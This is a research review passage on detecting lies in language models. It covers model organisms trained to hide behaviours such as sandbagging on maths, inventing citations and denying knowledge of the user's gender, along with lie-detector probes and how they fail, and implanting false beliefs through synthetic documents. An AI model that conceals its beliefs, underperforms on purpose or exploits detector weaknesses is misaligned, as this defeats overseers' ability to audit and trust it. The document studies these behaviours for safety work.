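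A prompt can also change a model's belief, in which case an apparent lie would be an honest error. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it dropped the claim only in response to convincing evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not make it this persistent. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. The different results from the two wordings support this, but a model could also have learned to keep claiming whatever identity its instructions state.

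A test that labels replies using the model's written reasoning can easily identify a lie when the model writes that it intends to deceive. But if the model lies without mentioning it, the test labels the reply honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch those lies.

### Organisms that reason about their secrets

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms with public weights and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they are said to lie about. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One set was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

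Many of these organisms were built from Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about its own behaviour are unreliable. Even without special training, it gave false confessions on 17.5–20% of the questions about hidden behaviours, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 new organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven hidden behaviours between them. For example, one kind invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety, and another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions asked in English. Of two other kinds, one treats every user as female and the other treats every user as male, and both deny knowing the user's gender.

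To make each organism, the researchers wrote a prompt that described the hidden behaviour and collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions. They removed any reply whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief, and another model made small edits for consistency. They then trained the model on these replies, leaving out the prompt so that the model would behave the same way without it.

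#### The translation test

In French, some words agree with the speaker's gender. When a user asked the "female" organism to translate a sentence about going to the bakery and being pleased with the trip, it reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

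An interpretationist would want this kind of evidence in the SmartVault case, because the model acts on the belief in a task that doesn't ask about it. However, the researchers had trained the model on its reasoning as well as its answers, so the reasoning might not reflect how it reached the answers. They therefore wrote questions that differed from those in training and to which the secret was relevant.

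On these questions, the Qwen 3.5 gender organisms acted on the gender assumption they were trained to hold 60% of the time, and the Qwen 3.6 ones did so 78% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, which included a puzzle disguised as part of a hedge fund interview. Even an organism that fully held the belief would score below 100%, since some questions have good answers that don't depend on it.

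Earlier organisms did worse. One that was supposed to treat users as female assumed they were male 23% of the time, and another that was supposed to treat them as male did so only 49% of the time. The new organisms are better tests of a lie detector, but their beliefs still don't show up everywhere they should.

### Four lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- *Reasoning judge*: another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's reasoning, but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
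- *Apollo probe*: the researchers show the model the beginnings of factual statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and train a probe to tell which instruction it received. The probe then scores new replies by averaging over their tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed this method.
- *Did-You-Lie probe*: the researchers ask the model whether it has just lied, and the probe reads the activations where it answers yes or no.
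- *Unrelated questions*: the researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation. A classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers.

The first test of the detectors used 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that had been told or encouraged to lie. It used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that the models got right under a neutral prompt. The test included 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

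All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge did much worse on some models that don't write out their reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B.

The trained organisms were much harder for the other three detectors. The table gives median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
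|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUC was 0.75, so part of the problem was a misplaced threshold, as with the logic questions that Villuri and colleagues studied. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and this setting didn't suit the organisms.

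The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, partly because the researchers, when making them, kept only replies in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do on a model whose reasoning didn't reveal its belief.

To test whether training had caused the drop, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the prompt describing the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored at chance (0.50 and 0.51), so they fail on this kind of lie whether or not the model has been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training seems to have weakened that probe.

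It is less clear why. Training may have left the model lying in a way the probe could not detect. Or it may have made the denial a habit, so that the model no longer represented it as a lie even though it could still write the correct reasoning. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need another way to establish what the model believed when it answered.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

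How good a detector needs to be depends on its purpose. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope, that lie detectors will be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model, and a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For example, a detector might support the claim, with at least 95% confidence, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

Under the weak hope, a detector can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Cooney and colleagues give two reasons to aim for this. Developers ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and a model might have a harmful goal without being aware of it. Their argument for the strong hope is that a model would probably need to be aware of its goal to pursue a complicated plan over many conversations. Evidence of that awareness could help developers distinguish a plan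 from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again.

A correction to the Apollo probe's published results shows how hard the strong hope is to fulfill. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies each reply by its average score. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing prompts from 96% to 73.2%.

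Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a model is concealing a certain goal. The model denies having the goal, and the probe does not flag the denial. With the original detection rate, the chance that the model is concealing the goal is now

(0.2 × 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 1.0%

With the corrected rate, it is

(0.2 × 0.268) / (0.2 × 0.268 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 6.3%

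Only the original rate would justify the claim with 95% confidence. Both calculations assume that the probe works as well on this model as it did on the role-playing prompts. If it does no better than chance on this model, the probability stays at 20%.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current method comes close to meeting the strong hope, but they still think the weak hope is realistic. This seems right. Their organisms may even be too easy to detect, because nobody trained them to evade the detectors. All 13 organisms also came from two closely related models, so other models could give different results.

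### Detectors that work on one kind of lie

Lie detectors also fail to generalise outside the organisms. Kretschmar and colleagues' Liars' Bench collects several kinds of lie from open models, and both the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method performed near chance on many of those kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using Liars' Bench conversations in which models had been told to deceive users about simple facts.

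With full access to the models' layers and the most training data, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.99 on new examples of the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. The other kinds included denying knowledge of an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, and keeping up a false self-description. More training data often made the results on these other kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in that data.

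The worst results came from multiple-choice questions on which a model gave wrong answers to users with a harmful purpose, with an AUC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Wrong labels may partly explain these results. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama answers, its judgments differed from 34% of the labels that marked a lie and 13% of those that marked an honest answer. In an earlier version of the same test, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma often picked a wrong answer and then told the user that it had done so on purpose, which made the answer barely deceptive.

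In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that different kinds of deception need different probes. They trained 2,000 Apollo-type probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and deceptive instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3%.

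On ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, the usual instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative gave 0.721, and picking the best probe for each set gave 0.797. The largest gain was on MASK questions about known facts, where instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697.

Some of the matched probes' advantage must be luck, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner using the same data they scored it on. But in further tests on artificial data, probes chosen in advance to match a type of deception also often beat the usual probe. In practice, an auditor would need to know what kind of lie to expect before choosing a matched probe.

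Lies may not all share a single internal state. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent could learn to expect the tactic even if the program found each move by a separate search and had no representation of the tactic. If lies are like this, the internal state that a detector learns to recognise in some lies might be absent from others.

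### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also give a model a false belief instead of training it to lie. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe 24 false claims, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For their main method, they generated many kinds of documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

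They compared this with two other methods: a prompt written to be as convincing as possible and a technique that edits selected weights. The claims ranged from plausible alternative outcomes of recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

#### How deep the beliefs went

A model might only repeat a claim it has been taught, so the researchers tested whether it used the claim in other tasks. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, to discuss safety rules in a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given the prompt or the documents usually relied on the false claim unless it was obviously false. Models with edited weights mostly did not rely on it.

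The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and asked what they really believed. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had only been given the prompt often abandoned the claim. Those trained on the documents usually defended it and sometimes tried to convince the other model.

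Models held obvious falsehoods less firmly. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Herrmann and Levinstein would presumably see this as a failure of coherence, and it is hard to say which response reflects what the model believes.

Linear probes gave similar results. The claims implanted through document training usually looked like true statements in the model's activations, while the prompted claims did not. Document training again worked less well when a claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

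The results for prompts seem to conflict with Gemini's conviction that it was Qwen. But a prompt may be able to change a model's belief about its identity even if it can't change one about baking. Slocum and colleagues also found that plausible claims are easier to implant, and a model has little independent evidence about its own name.

#### What an implanted belief can test

Probes for truth, belief and predicted acceptance would classify most facts the same way, but an implanted claim can show which one a probe detects. If a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe for its belief should classify that claim as true, but a probe for what informed people accept should not.

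The probe results therefore suggest that the activations reflect what the model has learned, not just what is true. They are weaker evidence that the probes detect belief rather than predicted acceptance, because everyone in the documents also accepts the false claim. To distinguish the two, researchers could implant the claim and then reward the model for answering 350°F, as real evaluators would. A probe that detects belief should still score 450°F higher than 350°F.

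Smith and colleagues had hoped that models trained to hold a false belief and lie about it would avoid the problem of labels. They concluded that researchers would still have to check whether the belief had taken hold, which is about as hard as finding out what an ordinary model believes. Training the model to hide the belief makes this harder, because asking the model no longer reveals it. They suggest implanting beliefs that affect other behaviour, as a belief about the user's gender affects a French translation. Researchers could also check with a probe, but the model would then not be independent evidence that the probe works.

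### Hidden answers and missing answers

A model that gives a wrong answer on a test may be hiding the right one or may not know it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tries to tell the difference by adapting a forensic method called the Concealed Information Test. An investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several plausible alternatives and checks whether the suspect responds more strongly to the true one.

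The version for language models uses multiple-choice questions. On questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, the researcher subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from those for the correct one. The average of these differences, w, is a direction in activation space. For a new question, each option j gets the score

rⱼ = w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of activations at the option's last token. The method treats the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises as correct.

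When eight models were prompted to hide answers they knew, the method recovered 70–87% of those answers. On questions the models couldn't answer, it found the correct option 28–40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also recovered 85% of the answers hidden by a model trained to underperform. After unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, the method's accuracy fell to about its level on questions the model could never answer.

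In Villuri and colleagues' terms, this is a way to distinguish concealment from absence. Dingeto also found that adding the direction to the activations for a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, versus 0.5% for random directions, so the model uses the direction to some extent. But the method learns from exam questions on which the true answer is also the one evaluators accept, so it could be finding the answer the model predicts evaluators will accept. Any such readout can also fail on a model trained against it.

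### Decoders that answer in words

A probe gives a number for a question that researchers chose in advance, while some newer methods let an auditor ask open questions and get answers in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to explain activations in words. They report that these oracles match or exceed the best earlier methods on tests of whether an auditor can uncover what a model is hiding. Cooney and colleagues caution that it can be hard to get reliable and general evidence from such methods.

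A decoder can produce a fluent explanation that isn't based on the activations. If many model organisms conceal the user's gender, a decoder could learn to mention gender regardless of the activations, and it would guess the right one half the time. Researchers can rule this out only if they know what each organism conceals and check that the decoder's answer changes when the concealed fact does.

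Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested elicitation methods on three families of models they had built to use a secret but deny knowing it. They scored each method by whether it helped another language model guess the secret. The methods that did best overall supplied the beginning of a reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without any examination of the model's internals.

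This works for finding secrets, but it is weaker evidence about beliefs. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a neutral opening such as "The answer is" probably doesn't change the model's belief, but one that contains part of the answer may. The opening could also prompt the model to simulate a different speaker, whose words might not match what the model would otherwise conclude.

#### A second personality

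In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a model to review its own replies as an "honest persona". The persona is a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model answers a user, then switched on for the review. OpenAI's confession training also has a model report on its own answer, but it changes the weights that produce the answer.

The researchers tested the persona on a copy of a model organism designed by Anthropic. The organism, based on Llama 3.3 70B, had learned to put invented quirks into its replies and to deny doing so. One quirk was giving a country's population in brackets. Half of the replies in the test contained a quirk.

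| Reviewer | Replies with a quirk flagged | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organism itself, without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues summarise this as 96% accuracy compared with almost 0%, but those figures measure different things. The 96% includes clean replies, on which the organism was always right because it never admitted to anything. The ordinary Llama is a better comparison for latent knowledge, since it could judge only from the text. The persona's advantage over it was still large, at about 24 percentage points. The persona also often named the specific quirk, and a version trained without examples of similar misbehaviour did equally well overall.

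This is good evidence that the persona used information that an outside reader didn't have, but it doesn't show that the persona read what the organism believed while writing the reply. The organism had learned about the quirks in training, so the persona could have recognised one in the finished text. The most accurate versions also processed the whole conversation again with the extra weights switched on, which changed the activations. Versions that used the original activations averaged 85–87%.

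#### Is the persona guessing what the labeller would say?

The persona was trained on reviews written by another language model, so it could also have learned to predict that model's labels, which would make it a version of the human simulator. Dietz and colleagues tried to make the labels harder to predict by giving the labelling model information that a reader of the reply would lack. The labelling model saw answers to the same task with and without a prompt that encouraged misbehaviour, and was told which were which.

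They then estimated how much the persona relied on clues in the text. They trained Gemma 3 12B to review its own replies and swapped the system prompts, so that replies written under a neutral prompt appeared with one that encouraged misbehaviour, and vice versa. This reduced the persona's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. They repeated the swap with a Gemma persona trained on Qwen3 14B's replies. This persona had to rely on the text because Gemma had no access to Qwen's thinking, and its accuracy fell by 4.5 points.

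Dietz and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.7 points to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. On this estimate, clues in the text account for about half the effect. The subtraction assumes these clues matter equally for both sets of replies, which may not be true because the two models write differently. The persona also did badly at spotting invented statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest a model may make up a number without representing it as false, in which case the persona would have no hidden belief to report.
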